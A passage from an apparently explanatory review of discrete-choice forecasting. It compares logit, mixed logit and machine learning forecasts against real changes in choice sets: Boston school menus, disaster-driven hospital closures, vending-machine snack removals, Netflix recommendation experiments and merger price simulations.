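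Pathak and Shi attribute much of the error to predicting the wrong number of children from each neighbourhood. This fits K1 well: when they combined real families' choices with the predicted numbers, the error for children without a place was 22, the same as in the original forecast. In K2 the error fell from 41 to 15, so the predicted mix of children, or their predicted choices, must have contributed a good deal to the original error.

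The fall in new applicants also complicates the claim that the logit works well with the right inputs. Pathak and Shi could not tell whether Boston had fewer young children that year or whether more families had chosen charter schools, private schools or other towns. If some families left because they disliked their new menus, a complete model should have predicted that choice, and giving the logit the actual applicants would hide its failure to do so. Pathak and Shi suggest that a model in which families also decide whether to apply might have done better.

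### Predicting the choices themselves

Pathak and Shi also compared the families' rankings with forecasts for the actual applicants. In K1, the logit mispredicted 54 percent of first choices and the rule mispredicted 59 percent. In K2, the figures were 32 and 33 percent. Many K2 applicants already had a place in a Boston school, and such applicants usually rank their current programme first, as both models predicted.

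The differences were larger for the schools' shares of first choices. Making the rule's K1 forecast match the actual shares in an average neighbourhood would require moving 41 percent of the children to a different school, compared with 20 percent for the logit. In K2, the figures were 22 and 15 percent. The rule forecasts shares poorly because it assigns all similar children from the same street to the same school. A logit spreads them across schools, even if it doesn't predict which child will go where.

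The logit's errors in these shares were about the same as in a back-test on 2013, when the menus had not changed. They fell from 22 to 20 percent in K1 and from 16 to 15 percent in K2. This comparison flatters the logit, because the new menus were shorter, which made even random guesses more accurate. When Pathak and Shi instead tested predictions of which of two schools a family preferred, the logit's error rate rose from 18 to 23 percent in K1 and from 10 to 12 percent in K2. The new menus probably made forecasting somewhat harder, but the logit's errors did not rise sharply.

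The mixed logit's extra flexibility hardly helped. Pathak and Shi suggest that their records already captured most of the relevant differences between families. The records included the walking distance from each home to each school, which schools siblings attended, and the typical income in the area. A forecaster with less detailed records might benefit more from a mixed logit.

### Did tastes stay the same?

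Refitting the logit to the 2014 choices improved it only slightly. The error in predicting first choices fell from 54 to 49 percent in K1 and from 32 to 31 percent in K2. For the three outcomes that mattered to the school system, refitting made almost no difference, and it slightly increased the error for access to good schools.

Tastes changed a little. Pathak and Shi found statistically significant differences between the 2013 and 2014 estimates, but these were too small to affect the forecasts much.

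An assumption about how many schools families would rank, separate from which schools they preferred, mattered more. The forecasts assumed that every family would rank ten schools if its menu had that many. Using the actual list lengths in the refitted model reduced the error for access from 7 to 3 points in K1 and from 13 to 7 in K2. If other families list fewer schools than expected, fewer of them compete for the remaining places at good schools.

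The reform also changed how families saw their options. A new website displayed each school's tier and distance next to its name, which earlier brochures had not done. Pathak and Shi cite an experiment by Justine Hastings and Jeffrey Weinstein in Charlotte, North Carolina, in which information about schools changed the schools' shares by about 5 percent.

If the website had made families care more about tiers, more of them would have put a top-tier school first than the old estimates predicted. The share was no higher than predicted in K1 and only a few percentage points higher in K2. The rule predicted that more than half of families would put a top-tier school first, but fewer than 35 percent did, so people who expected parents to follow the official ratings had greatly overestimated the ratings' influence.

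This evidence can't separate the effect of the website from the effect of the new menus, because every family got both at once. Greater interest in tiers could have offset some other error in the logit. A cleaner test would have given some families the new menus in the old format.

### Choosing between plans

Boston had considered seven new plans. Pathak and Shi compared forecasts for these plans and the old zones with the standard described earlier, a logit refitted to the 2014 choices. They used the 2014 applicants for this comparison. The table shows how often each forecast ranked two plans in the opposite order from that standard.

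| Forecast | Pairs of plans in the opposite order |
|---|---|
| Logit fitted to 2013 choices, with 2014 applicants | 5% |
| Logit fitted to 2013 choices, with 2013 applicants | 16% |
| Rule, with 2013 applicants | 32% |

Random guesses would reverse half the pairs. The first two rows use the same model and differ only in the applicants, so using the wrong applicants tripled the number of reversals.

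In the Allston-Brighton neighbourhood, for example, the logit with 2013 applicants put K1 children's chance of a good school at 96.3 percent under the plan Boston chose and 94.5 percent under a six-zone plan. The logit refitted with 2014 choices and applicants put these chances at 77.5 and 87.3 percent. The rule's forecast was worse, since it put the chance under the existing three zones at 100 percent, the highest of any plan, while the refitted logit put it at 72 percent, the lowest. Pathak and Shi acknowledge that Boston might have picked a different plan if it had known who would apply.

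### Why there was no purely statistical forecast

In the published version of their study, Pathak and Shi conclude that the choice models do not consistently beat "a much simpler heuristic" unless given the correct inputs. They did not compare the choice models with a statistical model fitted to the same records. In an earlier version, they explain why they found it hard to forecast the outcomes directly from the menus, without modelling each family's choice.

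One difficulty is describing the menus. With 80 schools, a neighbourhood could have any of about 1.2 × 10^24 menus, so a statistical model would need to summarise them with a few numbers. The summary would also have to include other families' menus, because a child who is certain to get into an excellent school when no one else can apply has little chance when the whole city can.

The other difficulty is that Boston's menus had hardly changed between 1988 and 2013, which left little variation to learn from. They differed between zones, but so did the families and the schools, so comparing zones would have suffered from choice set confounding.

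These difficulties apply to forecasting assignments directly from menus. Forecasting the rankings would have been much easier. For example, an analyst could have taken the lists that families in each neighbourhood submitted in 2013, crossed off the schools no longer available to them, and run the assignment procedure on what remained. This method would still assume fixed rankings, but it would not require a logit formula or estimated tastes. The analyst would also have needed a rule for placing newly added schools on the lists, but those schools received only 7 percent of first choices in K1 and 5 percent in K2.

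## Hospital closures as a test of utility models and machine learning

Raval and colleagues compared a logit with statistical models fitted to the same records, which the Boston study had not done. They tested the models on American patients after natural disasters had closed six hospitals. Disasters suit this purpose because they close hospitals without warning. A hospital that closes for financial reasons has often been losing patients for years, and whatever drove them away may still affect choices after the closure.

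### Six closures

| Hospital | Disaster | Share of local admissions before closing | Earlier admissions, used to fit the models | Later admissions, used to test them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. John's, Santa Monica | Northridge earthquake, 1994 | 17% | 97,030 | 18,130 |
| Sumter Regional, rural Georgia | Tornado, 2007 | 50% | 6,940 | 5,092 |
| NYU Langone, New York | Superstorm Sandy, 2012 | 9% | 79,950 | 16,696 |
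| Bellevue, New York | Superstorm Sandy, 2012 | 11% | 46,260 | 9,152 |
| Coney Island, New York | Superstorm Sandy, 2012 | 18% | 46,588 | 9,666 |
| Moore Medical Center, Oklahoma | Tornado, 2013 | 11% | 9,763 | 3,920 |

For each hospital, the researchers took the postcodes that supplied 90 percent of its patients and dropped any where fewer than 4 percent of patients used it. They combined the least used of the other hospitals into a single "outside option". They left out the month of the disaster to exclude people it had injured. In Santa Monica they waited until the local freeway had reopened.

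The simplest model ignored differences between patients. All the others used some or all of the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The logit also used the travel time from the patient's postcode to each hospital. The machine learning models used the postcode itself but no travel times, so they had to learn from past choices which hospitals people in each area tended to use.

### Choices predicted correctly

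After each closure, the researchers counted how often patients went to the hospital that a model gave the highest probability. The table gives the average over the six closures, weighted equally, and the results for the two most unusual closures.

| Model | Average | Moore | Sumter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate shares (everyone goes to the largest remaining hospital) | 28.6% | 19.6% | 46.2% |
| Logit | 39.6% | 29.5% | 61.5% |
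| Shares within groups of similar patients | 41.4% | 33.6% | 60.6% |
| Single decision tree | 44.1% | 46.1% | 57.3% |
| Penalised regression | 45.6% | 48.0% | 58.9% |
| Random forest | 46.4% | 48.1% | 62.8% |
| Gradient boosting | 46.4% | 47.2% | 61.9% |

The random forest beat the logit at all six hospitals, though only narrowly at Sumter. Its average lead was almost seven points, but this falls to 4.5 points without Moore, where the logit did very badly.

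A random hold-out sample would have given roughly the right ranking. When the researchers held out a fifth of the earlier admissions, boosting and the forest again came first, with 24 to 25 percent more correct predictions than the logit. After the disasters, their lead was 20.5 percent. The single tree's lead fell further, from 21 to 15 percent, and the penalised regression's fell very little.

These results favour machine learning, but they are not evidence against utility maximisation. The penalised regression is a logit whose variables an algorithm chose. The tree and the forest give each patient a set of probabilities and renormalise them when a hospital closes, as a logit does. No patient's predicted chance of using a remaining hospital can fall, so every forecast satisfies regularity. The comparison is therefore mainly between a formula economists wrote in advance and patterns an algorithm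 found in the records. It also leaves out mixed logits, which Raval and colleagues say researchers had rarely used for hospitals.

### Patients who lost their likely hospital

In five of the six areas, more than 80 percent of patients had been using other hospitals, so forecasting their choices after the closure is much like forecasting them before it. To find the patients whose choices the disaster probably changed, the researchers grouped people by postcode, severity, age and diagnosis, and calculated what share of each group had used the closed hospital.

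The table shows how many more correct predictions each method made than the logit, in percent. A negative figure means the logit did better.

| Chance of using the closed hospital | Random forest | Boosting | Penalised regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All closures, under 10% | 23.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| All closures, 10–30% | 19.9 | 20.2 | 16.3 |
| All closures, over 30% | 12.3 | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| Sumter, under 15% | −0.1 | 1.1 | −5.2 |
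| Sumter, 15–50% | 13.2 | 14.5 | −2.4 |
| Sumter, 50–80% | −0.8 | −5.2 | −6.4 |
| Sumter, over 80% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −2.6 |

The advantage of machine learning is half as large for the patients most likely to have lost their hospital. At Sumter, which had half the market, every machine learning method did worse than the logit for patients with at least a 50 percent chance of having gone there. The random forest's shortfall was under 1 percent and could easily be due to chance, while the shortfalls of boosting and the penalised regression were too large to be explained that way.

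This reversal comes from a single rural area, and the pattern there is uneven, since the forest and boosting did best for patients with a 15 to 50 percent chance. The decline in the advantage is better established, because it also appears among patients in New York and Santa Monica who had stayed in the closed hospital before. For them, the three best machine learning methods made 6 to 7 percent more correct predictions than the logit, compared with 14 to 16 percent more for all patients of those hospitals.

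### Small groups or missing travel times

Suppose 90 of the 100 patients in a postcode used the hospital that closed. A decision tree that puts this postcode in its own group can predict where those 90 will go only from the choices of the other ten. A logit can estimate how much people dislike travelling from the choices of all patients in the region, then apply that estimate to the distances from this postcode to the remaining hospitals.

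The example illustrates both explanations that Raval and colleagues considered. One is that the trees split patients into groups too small for the new conditions. The software chose the group size by testing predictions on the old records, which still included the closed hospital's patients. The other is that economists' knowledge, here that travel time explains most of the differences between places, becomes more valuable after a large change.

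To test the explanation based on group size, the researchers compared forests with minimum group sizes of 10 and 100 patients. If small groups were the problem, the larger minimum should have improved predictions for the patients most affected, but it did not. For patients with more than a 30 percent chance of having used the closed hospital, both forests made about 12 percent more correct predictions than the logit. At Sumter, for patients with a 50 to 80 percent chance, the forest with a minimum of 100 did 11 percent worse than the logit, and the forest with a minimum of 10 did 1 percent worse.

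The researchers concluded that travel time was the more likely explanation. But larger groups also mix patients who live in different places, which could cancel out any gain from having more patients in each group. The test therefore shows that enlarging the groups is a poor remedy, but not how much harm the small groups did. A more direct test would add travel times to the forest, or remove them from the logit, and see whether the gap between the two models changed.

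### Combining the forecasts

Raval and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model should get in a combined forecast. They chose non-negative weights, summing to 100 percent, that brought the weighted average of the models' probabilities closest to patients' actual choices.

| Model | Held-out earlier admissions | Later admissions | Later admissions, over 30% chance of having used the closed hospital |
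|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2% | 9% | 18% |
| Penalised regression | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| Random forest | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Boosting | 67% | 43% | 27% |

The single tree and the grouped shares received the rest of the weight. At Sumter, the logit's weight rose from 11 percent before the tornado to between 48 and 57 percent afterwards. Evidently, a model can help predict choices after a large closure even when it adds almost nothing under stable conditions.

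The penalised regression's weight also rose, and travel time can't be the reason because that model didn't use it. The researchers had no explanation, though they noted that the regression fitted random variation in the old records less closely than the trees did. This suggests that overfitting may have mattered after all.

A forecaster would not know the later weights in advance. With weights from the held-out earlier admissions, the combined forecast made 21.4 percent more correct predictions than the logit, hardly better than the 20.5 percent for the forest or boosting alone. Those weights were too low for the logit at Sumter, where it turned out to be most useful, and the combined forecast beat the logit there by only 0.9 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the forest.

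Raval and colleagues recommend the random forest where the choice set stays the same. It also took only six minutes on the largest data set, compared with 16 hours for boosting and six days for the penalised regression. For large changes to the choice set, they suggest using an economic model, either alone or alongside machine learning. Their accuracy results only modestly support this, since the forest was about as accurate as the logit even for the worst-affected patients. The case for an economic model is stronger when a new hospital opens, because an analyst using the logit has to assume only one constant for that hospital, whereas an analyst using the forest would have to assume its appeal to hundreds of groups in each of thousands of trees.

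### What the accuracy measure leaves out

When a hospital closes, renormalising multiplies a patient's chances of using each of the other hospitals by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Counting correct predictions therefore tests whether a model ranks the right remaining hospital first, not whether renormalisation gives the right diversion ratios.

The researchers also scored the predicted probabilities, using the root mean squared error. By this measure, the forest and boosting were only about 3.7 percent better than the logit on average. The choice of measure mattered most at Sumter, where the change was largest. There, all the machine learning methods were worse than the logit, by 0.7 percent for the forest, 1.5 percent for boosting, 6.7 percent for the penalised regression and 12.3 percent for the single tree.

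### Where the displaced patients went

Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, tested forecasts of diversion from the same six hospitals. This companion study compares eight models from the logit family, which range from simple market shares to separate shares for many small groups of patients. It doesn't include random forests or boosting.

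American competition regulators use such forecasts because insurers negotiate prices with hospitals. An insurer can threaten to stop covering an expensive hospital, and the threat is stronger if patients like another hospital almost as much. A merger between the two hospitals weakens the threat. In *Industrial Reorganization*, a set of slides discussing an early draft, Ho (2015) argued that a disaster that closes a hospital may therefore be exactly the right test here, although a small price change would be a better test for ordinary shops.

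The researchers calculated each observed diversion ratio as a hospital's gain in share divided by the closed hospital's old share. If a hospital with 20 percent of patients closes and another grows from 10 to 14 percent, the ratio is 4/20, or 20 percent. They compared 94 such ratios with the forecasts.

All eight models underpredicted diversion to hospitals that took large shares of the displaced patients. In the model based on groups of similar patients, the shortfall grew by about 3.5 percentage points for each extra 10 points of observed diversion, and by 4.3 points among patients who could not easily have delayed treatment because it was urgent or they were giving birth. For a hospital that took 20 percent of the displaced patients, this model typically forecast about 15 percent. Three models did worse, with the shortfall growing by about 6 points for each extra 10. One of these ignored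 differences between patients. The other two had no alternative-specific constants, so they could account for each hospital's popularity only through measured features such as its nursing levels.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the forecasts were right on average. Suppose a model forecasts that two hospitals will each receive 10 percent of the closed hospital's patients, but because of unpredictable events one receives 5 percent and the other 15. The average forecast is correct, but the model has underpredicted the larger diversion. Raval and colleagues corrected for sampling error, which is one source of such differences, but there are others, such as a hospital hiring a popular surgeon.

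The errors by distance are stronger evidence of a real bias, because analysts know the distances beforehand. Among the urgent patients, the grouped model underpredicted diversion to each closer-than-average hospital by 1.2 points. It overpredicted diversion by 7.4 points for the outside option, which consists mostly of distant hospitals.

The grouped model predicted the most individual choices correctly, but its diversion forecasts were no better than those of a logit with only travel times and a constant for each hospital. So the forest, which was best at predicting individual choices, might not have been best at predicting diversion.

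### People who dislike travelling

Patients of the closed hospital may have minded travelling more than other patients with the same age, illness and postcode did. If so, they would have been especially likely to choose another nearby hospital when theirs closed. A plain logit does not account for such unrecorded differences.

Raval and colleagues therefore took the logit that had only travel times and hospital constants and let the dislike of travel vary from patient to patient, using a *random coefficient*, as in a mixed logit. The shortfall for each extra 10 points of diversion fell from 4.3 points to between 3.2 and 3.5, an improvement of 20 to 25 percent. In Boston, by contrast, a mixed logit had hardly improved on the logit.

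This forecast did not rely on old records alone, since the researchers tried different amounts of variation in taste and picked the one that best matched diversion after the disasters. In one version, they set the amount for each closure using only the other five. But three of the six closures came from the same storm, and some of the New York areas overlap, so the other five were not wholly independent evidence. Even with the post-disaster data, most of the underprediction remained.

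### Displaced doctors

A hospital closure displaces doctors as well as patients. After Sandy, doctors who had regularly worked at NYU Langone made 45 percent of their admissions at Lenox Hill, another Manhattan hospital that had welcomed them. The grouped model forecast that Lenox Hill would take 7 percent of the displaced patients, but the hospital took 20 percent. Among hospitals with a large share of NYU's patients, Lenox Hill was the only one for which the model's forecast was too low.

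Raval and colleagues found no similar move by the doctors of Bellevue or Coney Island. Many of these doctors seem to have stopped admitting patients. Total admissions by the hospitals' regular doctors fell by 60 percent for NYU, 87 percent for Bellevue and almost 94 percent for Coney Island. Bellevue and Coney Island patients often needed a new doctor as well as a new hospital, and the new doctor may have preferred a closer hospital.

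Referrals can distort a forecast even if no doctor moves. In an example from the study, two doctors each see half of an area's patients. One sends 40 percent to the hospital that will close and 30 percent each to A and B. The other sends 60 percent to the closing hospital, 40 percent to B and none to A. Overall, A has 15 percent of patients and B has 35 percent, so renormalising these shares gives diversion ratios of 30 and 70 percent. But 60 percent of the displaced patients have the doctor who never uses A. If each doctor's remaining referrals keep their proportions, 20 percent of the displaced patients go to A and 80 percent to B.

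Whether to count the doctors' moves as a failure of the models depends on the purpose of the forecast. A health authority that permanently closes a hospital also displaces its doctors, so it needs to predict where they will go. When an insurer drops a hospital, the doctors stay where they are, so tests based on the disasters may understate how accurate the models would be.

### Other effects of the disasters

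The storms may also have changed demand directly. Ho pointed out that part of the Lower East Side, near Bellevue, was flooded for some time after Sandy. Monthly admissions fell by 6 to 14 percent across the six areas, so some people probably moved away or postponed treatment.

But damage to homes doesn't seem to explain the underprediction. At the three hospitals where the researchers could leave out the worst-hit postcodes, doing so raised the grouped model's shortfall for each extra 10 points of diversion from 3.7 to 4.6 points. Adjusting for changes in the mix of patients made little difference. In Raval and colleagues' machine learning study, the forest still beat the logit in the less damaged areas, by 4.5 percent at Sumter, 5.6 percent at Coney Island and 24 percent at St. John's.

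Crowding is not a convincing explanation either. Five New York hospitals filled up after Sandy. If they had turned patients away, they should have received fewer than the models forecast, but three received more and two received about as many as forecast.

Rival hospitals may also have tried to attract the displaced patients, which is harder to rule out. UCLA Medical Center tried to buy St. John's after the earthquake, and Phoebe Putney, a hospital in Georgia, merged with Sumter Regional. UCLA and Phoebe Putney had both received more of the displaced patients than the models forecast, perhaps because they sought them out. But Raval and colleagues had no data on such efforts, and the purchase attempt and merger may have come about simply because the rebuilt hospitals needed a partner with money.

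### Simulated closures and real ones

Other researchers have simulated closures instead of observing them. *Estimating diversion ratios in hospital mergers*, a paper for the UK competition authority, removes each hospital in England in turn and compares the diversion ratios from a demand model with those from a simpler method based on where family doctors refer their patients. Gravelle, Moscelli and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital closure in urban and rural areas and patients' welfare*, use a logit to estimate how much patients would lose if certain English hospitals closed. Simulations can show whether two methods agree, but both may be wrong in the same way, for instance if neither allows for patients who especially dislike travelling.

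Bankruptcies close hospitals without storm damage. After the Slotervaart hospital in Amsterdam went bankrupt in 2018, the Dutch competition authority (ACM) had to decide whether OLVG, a hospital very close by, could take over parts of it. ACM's *OLVG hospital allowed to acquire parts of Slotervaart hospital* explains that patients would have turned to OLVG anyway, based on their past choices and the travel times to other hospitals. Later admissions can't fully test that forecast, because the takeover went ahead and some patients may have followed their specialists to OLVG.

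Hospital records often include how far each patient travelled to the hospital they used. Together with the patient's postcode, that distance nearly reveals which hospital the patient chose, and a forecaster would not know it in advance. A fair test of machine learning on a hospital closure therefore has to give each model the distances to all the hospitals that were open instead.

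## Evidence from product removals, mergers and transfer between settings

A company can test a forecast by removing a snack from its vending machines for a few weeks, whereas nobody can close a hospital for that purpose. Such an experiment avoids the flooded homes and displaced doctors that complicated the hospital studies, although choosing a snack is a much smaller decision than choosing a hospital.

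### Removing snacks from vending machines

Conlon and Mortimer ran a product removal experiment on 66 vending machines in Chicago office buildings. They removed Snickers, Peanut M&Ms, Zoo Animal Crackers and Famous Amos chocolate chip cookies, one at a time, for two and a half to three weeks at each site. They removed each snack from all of a site's machines at once so that people couldn't get it on another floor.

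This left them with no untouched machines in the same building, so they had to compare the removal weeks with other weeks. Office snack sales often vary by more than 20 percent from one week to the next. While Snickers was missing, the machines sold an average of 5,358 snacks a week, compared with 4,892 in ordinary weeks. The increase is more likely to have occurred because many of the removals took place in the summer of 2007, when several sites were unusually busy, than because removing Snickers made people buy more snacks.

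To correct for this, Conlon and Mortimer assumed that removing a snack can't raise total sales, and can't lower them by more than the missing snack would have sold. For each machine, they compared a removal week only with those ordinary weeks that fitted this assumption. They then required every diversion ratio to be at least zero, and all the ratios, including the share of people who bought nothing, to add to 100 percent.

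These requirements changed the estimates substantially. Before the last step, 89.5 percent of Snickers buyers seemed to switch to a group of Nestlé sweets, but this figure came from about ten lost sales, and the final estimate was 0.7 percent. The estimate for Peanut M&Ms, which came from 954 lost sales, fell from 39 to 18 percent. About 23 percent of Snickers buyers bought nothing instead.

The table covers only the Snickers buyers who bought another snack. The first column of figures shows them divided in proportion to ordinary sales, as IIA implies. These figures are approximate because some machines did not stock every snack.

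| Snack bought instead of Snickers | In proportion to ordinary sales | Estimate from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut M&Ms | 7% | 24% |
| Twix | 4% | 21% |
| Rold Gold pretzels | 3% | 10% |
| Zoo Animal Crackers | 4% | 4% |

Proportional renormalisation, or a logit that treated all customers as alike, would have greatly underestimated the switch to other chocolate. The experiment doesn't show whether a mixed logit would have done better, because Conlon and Mortimer did not have one for these machines. Prices hardly varied within each type of snack, so past sales would have given such a model little information about substitution.

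The experiment can't test regularity either, because the analysis requires every diversion ratio to be at least zero, which assumes that no snack loses sales when another is removed. Before Conlon and Mortimer imposed this requirement, 26 of the 51 snacks with enough data appeared to lose sales when Snickers was removed. Random variation could easily explain those losses, but the requirement would also have hidden a real decoy effect.

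### Recommending some Netflix titles less often

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder experiment at Netflix, which changed how often the service recommended certain titles but left all of them available.

Their forecasts came from a random utility model with the logit formula. In the model, a viewer chooses one of about 7,000 titles each day or watches nothing. A title's utility depends on its characteristics, which the model learns from viewing records, and on the viewer's tastes, which a neural network infers from what they have watched. Titles get extra utility when Netflix recommends them. A version in which recommendations affected only which titles viewers considered was less accurate.

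The experiment lasted five weeks and had eight treatment groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix recommended one category of titles, such as films, more often and some other titles less often. The researchers calculated diversion ratios by dividing the change in each title's viewing by the total fall in viewing of the titles that Netflix had recommended less. These ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with forecasts from a model fitted only to users outside the treatment groups.

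This is good evidence that the model can predict which titles gain viewers when recommendations change. But the correlation would be just as high if the model had halved every diversion ratio, so it can't rule out the kind of underprediction that Raval and colleagues found for hospitals. The researchers report an R² of 0.73, but this is about the square of the correlation, so it may have the same limitation.

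Removing a title might produce different diversion because it also affects the people who like the title most, just as removing a product can have different effects from raising its price. Zielnicki and colleagues also used the model to simulate adding and removing titles, but Netflix kept the results confidential.

The model can't learn the characteristics of a new title from viewing records, because nobody has watched it. The researchers instead described new titles by their cast, genre and human-assigned tags. In the recommendation experiment, this version had an R² of 0.65. It was more accurate than the original model until the original had data from about 30 percent of the two million users in the sample. A smaller service might therefore do better with descriptions, even for titles it already has.

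Both versions are random utility models, so the experiment doesn't compare the two approaches.

### From diversion to prices after a merger

Competition regulators need diversion ratios mainly to predict prices. Conlon and Mortimer considered a hypothetical merger between Mars, which makes Snickers and M&Ms, and Kellogg's, which owned Zoo Animal Crackers. They estimated that 22 percent of the people who lost Zoo Animal Crackers switched to a Mars product. If Kellogg's raised the price of the crackers without merging, it would lose the profit from every customer who left, but a merged company would still earn money from those who switched to Mars.

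Conlon and Mortimer consider it reasonable to assume that each snack costs 15 cents to make and that the manufacturer sells it for 45 cents, a profit of 30 cents. The merged company therefore recovers an average of 0.22 × 30, or about 6.5 cents, from Mars snacks for each lost sale of Zoo Animal Crackers. This affects its pricing in the same way as a 6.5-cent rise in the cost of making the crackers.

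The price increase also depends on the shape of the demand curve. If the curve is a straight line, the company passes on half of the 6.5 cents and raises the price by about 3 cents. If a 1 percent price rise always reduces sales by the same percentage, the company raises the price by almost 20 cents. Both calculations use the same diversion ratio and hold other companies' prices fixed.

A *merger simulation* combines an estimated demand model with assumptions about how companies set prices, usually that each company chooses the most profitable prices for its own products, given its rivals' prices. If Mars and Kellogg's had already been coordinating, their merger might have little effect on prices. If the merger cut the cost of making the crackers by 6.5 cents, the merged company would have no reason to raise their price. A simulation could therefore predict the wrong price even with an excellent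 demand model.

Researchers can separate errors in the demand model from errors in the assumptions about pricing or costs by putting the actual prices after the merger into the demand model. Suppose a simulation predicted that a price would rise by 3 percent and sales would fall by 6 percent, but the price rose by 10 percent and sales fell by 20 percent. If the demand model predicts a fall of about 20 percent at the actual price, the error probably came from the assumptions about pricing or costs. This check can mislead if something other than the merger changed demand at the same time, because companies may have raised prices in response to that change.

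Craig Peters (2006) compared simulated fare changes from US airline mergers in the 1980s with the actual changes. The standard simulations did not generally predict these changes accurately. He attributed much of the error to changes in costs or to airlines setting prices differently than the simulations assumed. Later studies that Conlon and Mortimer cite also found that errors in predicted prices after mergers depended on how the remaining companies competed. One examined whether a beer merger had made it easier for brewers to coordinate their prices.

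An inaccurate merger simulation is therefore weak evidence against a utility model of demand. Most mergers change prices but leave the same products on sale, so even an accurate simulation would be only indirect evidence about closures and openings.

### Predicting for other groups of people

Andrews and colleagues tested whether models fitted to one group of people could predict another group's answers. They used 44 samples from experiments in which people stated the *certainty equivalent* of a lottery, the sure amount they considered worth as much as the lottery.

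One study compared two economic models with two machine learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression. The economic models were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, which also allows for people giving probabilities too much or too little weight. When the training and test data came from the same sample, both machine learning methods had smaller errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 samples. The differences were small, and prospect theory's average error was only 6 percent larger than the random forest's.

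The researchers then fitted each model to one sample and tested it on another. They divided the model's error on the second sample by the smallest error any model achieved when fitted directly to that sample. Across all pairs of samples, the middle 90 percent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often did well on new samples, but its worst results were much worse than prospect theory's.

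Predicting values was harder for new lotteries than for new people. In samples from 30 countries where people had valued almost the same lotteries, all the methods had similar errors. An example from the study shows why new lotteries are harder for some methods. Suppose the training data contain only a lottery with an even chance of $10 or nothing, which people value at $3. Expected utility and a decision tree that always predicts $3 can both fit this perfectly. The next lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts $10.80, but the tree still predicts $3.

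When the researchers tuned the machine learning methods by testing predictions within the training sample, the methods did worse on new samples than with their default settings. Training on three samples instead of one narrowed the gap with the economic models.

The study tests new settings, not new choice sets, because people valued one lottery at a time. It is most relevant to a clinic whose distance or waiting time lies outside the range in the records.

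Andrews and colleagues say that forecasts like those for BART and Boston's schools probably don't meet the main assumption of their method, that the training and test samples are random draws from the same population of samples. The method could still apply if researchers had many pairs of records from before and after similar changes. With six hospital closures, for example, the chance that a model's error on a seventh would lie between its smallest and largest errors so far is only 5 in 7. That figure assumes all seven are independent draws from the same population, but three of the six closures came from one storm.

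### Completeness and restrictiveness

If a model fits people's choices well but would have fitted almost any other choices equally well, the fit is weak evidence that the model describes how people choose. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) therefore uses two measures.

*Completeness* is the share of the predictable variation that a model captures. Suppose a simple baseline has an error of 100 on held-out data, a flexible benchmark has an error of 80, and the model has an error of 85. The model achieves 15 of the benchmark's 20 points of improvement over the baseline, so its completeness is 75 percent. A model that predicts better than the benchmark scores above 100 percent.

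*Restrictiveness* measures how badly a model fits conceivable data. Researchers simulate many patterns of behaviour that meet some basic conditions, fit the model to each, and divide its average error by the baseline's. A score near zero means the model can fit almost all of these patterns, while a score near one means it usually does little better than the baseline. The score also depends on how well the fitting method works, so a high score may mean only that the method learns slowly or fails.

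High completeness is more impressive in a restrictive model. For lottery valuations, a two-parameter version of prospect theory was almost as complete as an AI agent that could write and run its own code, even though the theory ruled out far more patterns. The restrictiveness scores were 0.584 for prospect theory and 0.025 for the agent.

### When a richer logit gives worse elasticities

Fudenberg and colleagues also applied these measures to demand for 24 products. They simulated 200 populations of shoppers and gave each method the market shares from 100 markets per population. They then tested each method's predictions for new markets with different combinations of price, sugar content and texture.

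The methods had to predict market shares and *price elasticities*. A product's own-price elasticity is the percentage change in its share when its price rises by 1 percent, and its cross-price elasticity is the percentage change when another product's price rises by 1 percent. The first three columns of figures in the table give restrictiveness, where lower scores mean smaller errors on the simulated data. The last column gives completeness on a separate set of cereal data, with TabPFN as the benchmark.

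| Method | Shares | Own-price elasticities | Cross-price elasticities | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.267 | 17% |
| Nested logit | 0.173 | 0.409 | 0.392 | 16% |
| Mixed logit | 0.140 | 0.310 | 0.416 | 17% |
| TabPFN | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.172 | 100% |
| AI agent | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.106 | 115% |

The mixed logit's error for shares was 23 percent smaller than the multinomial logit's, but its error for cross-price elasticities was 56 percent larger. The nested logit also predicted shares slightly better than the multinomial logit but both kinds of elasticity worse. These differences hardly changed when the models were given 200 markets instead of 100. A forecaster who chose the logit that best predicted shares would have picked the one that predicted cross-price elasticities worst.

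Fudenberg and colleagues fitted the models only to market shares, and they point out that the result concerns these fitted versions, not the best that each type of model could do. Data on second choices or changes in the choice set might have improved the mixed logit's elasticities, so the result doesn't mean that relaxing IIA is a mistake.

TabPFN and the AI agent predicted both shares and elasticities better than all three logits, but with only 50 markets, TabPFN's cross-price elasticities were worse than the multinomial logit's. The simulation also suited flexible methods, because the simulated shoppers maximised a utility that could be a curved function of price and sugar, while the three logits assumed it was linear. Every market had 24 products, so the test covered new combinations of attributes but not the removal or addition of products.

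The completeness scores are harder to interpret. The cereal data are a standard teaching example, which Conlon and Mortimer also used and labelled "fake data", so we may learn little about real shoppers from them. The same 24 cereals appear in every market, so TabPFN and the agent could learn that some were more popular than their attributes suggested. The three logits could not learn this because they had no alternative-specific constants for individual cereals.

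The agent fitted the cereal data 25 times, choosing a multinomial logit with a constant for each cereal 23 times and a mixed logit with such constants twice. When it outperformed the three logits on these data, logits with constants were therefore outperforming logits without them.

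## Models that combine utility restrictions with flexible estimation

The three logits that performed worse than more flexible methods in the simulated product markets assumed that utility changes linearly with price and sugar. Utility maximisation doesn't require this assumption. An analyst can assume that people choose their favourite option, or something weaker, and use an algorithm to learn the rest from data. Such a model's predictions after a closure depend heavily on which assumptions the analyst kept.

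### Letting an algorithm choose the nests

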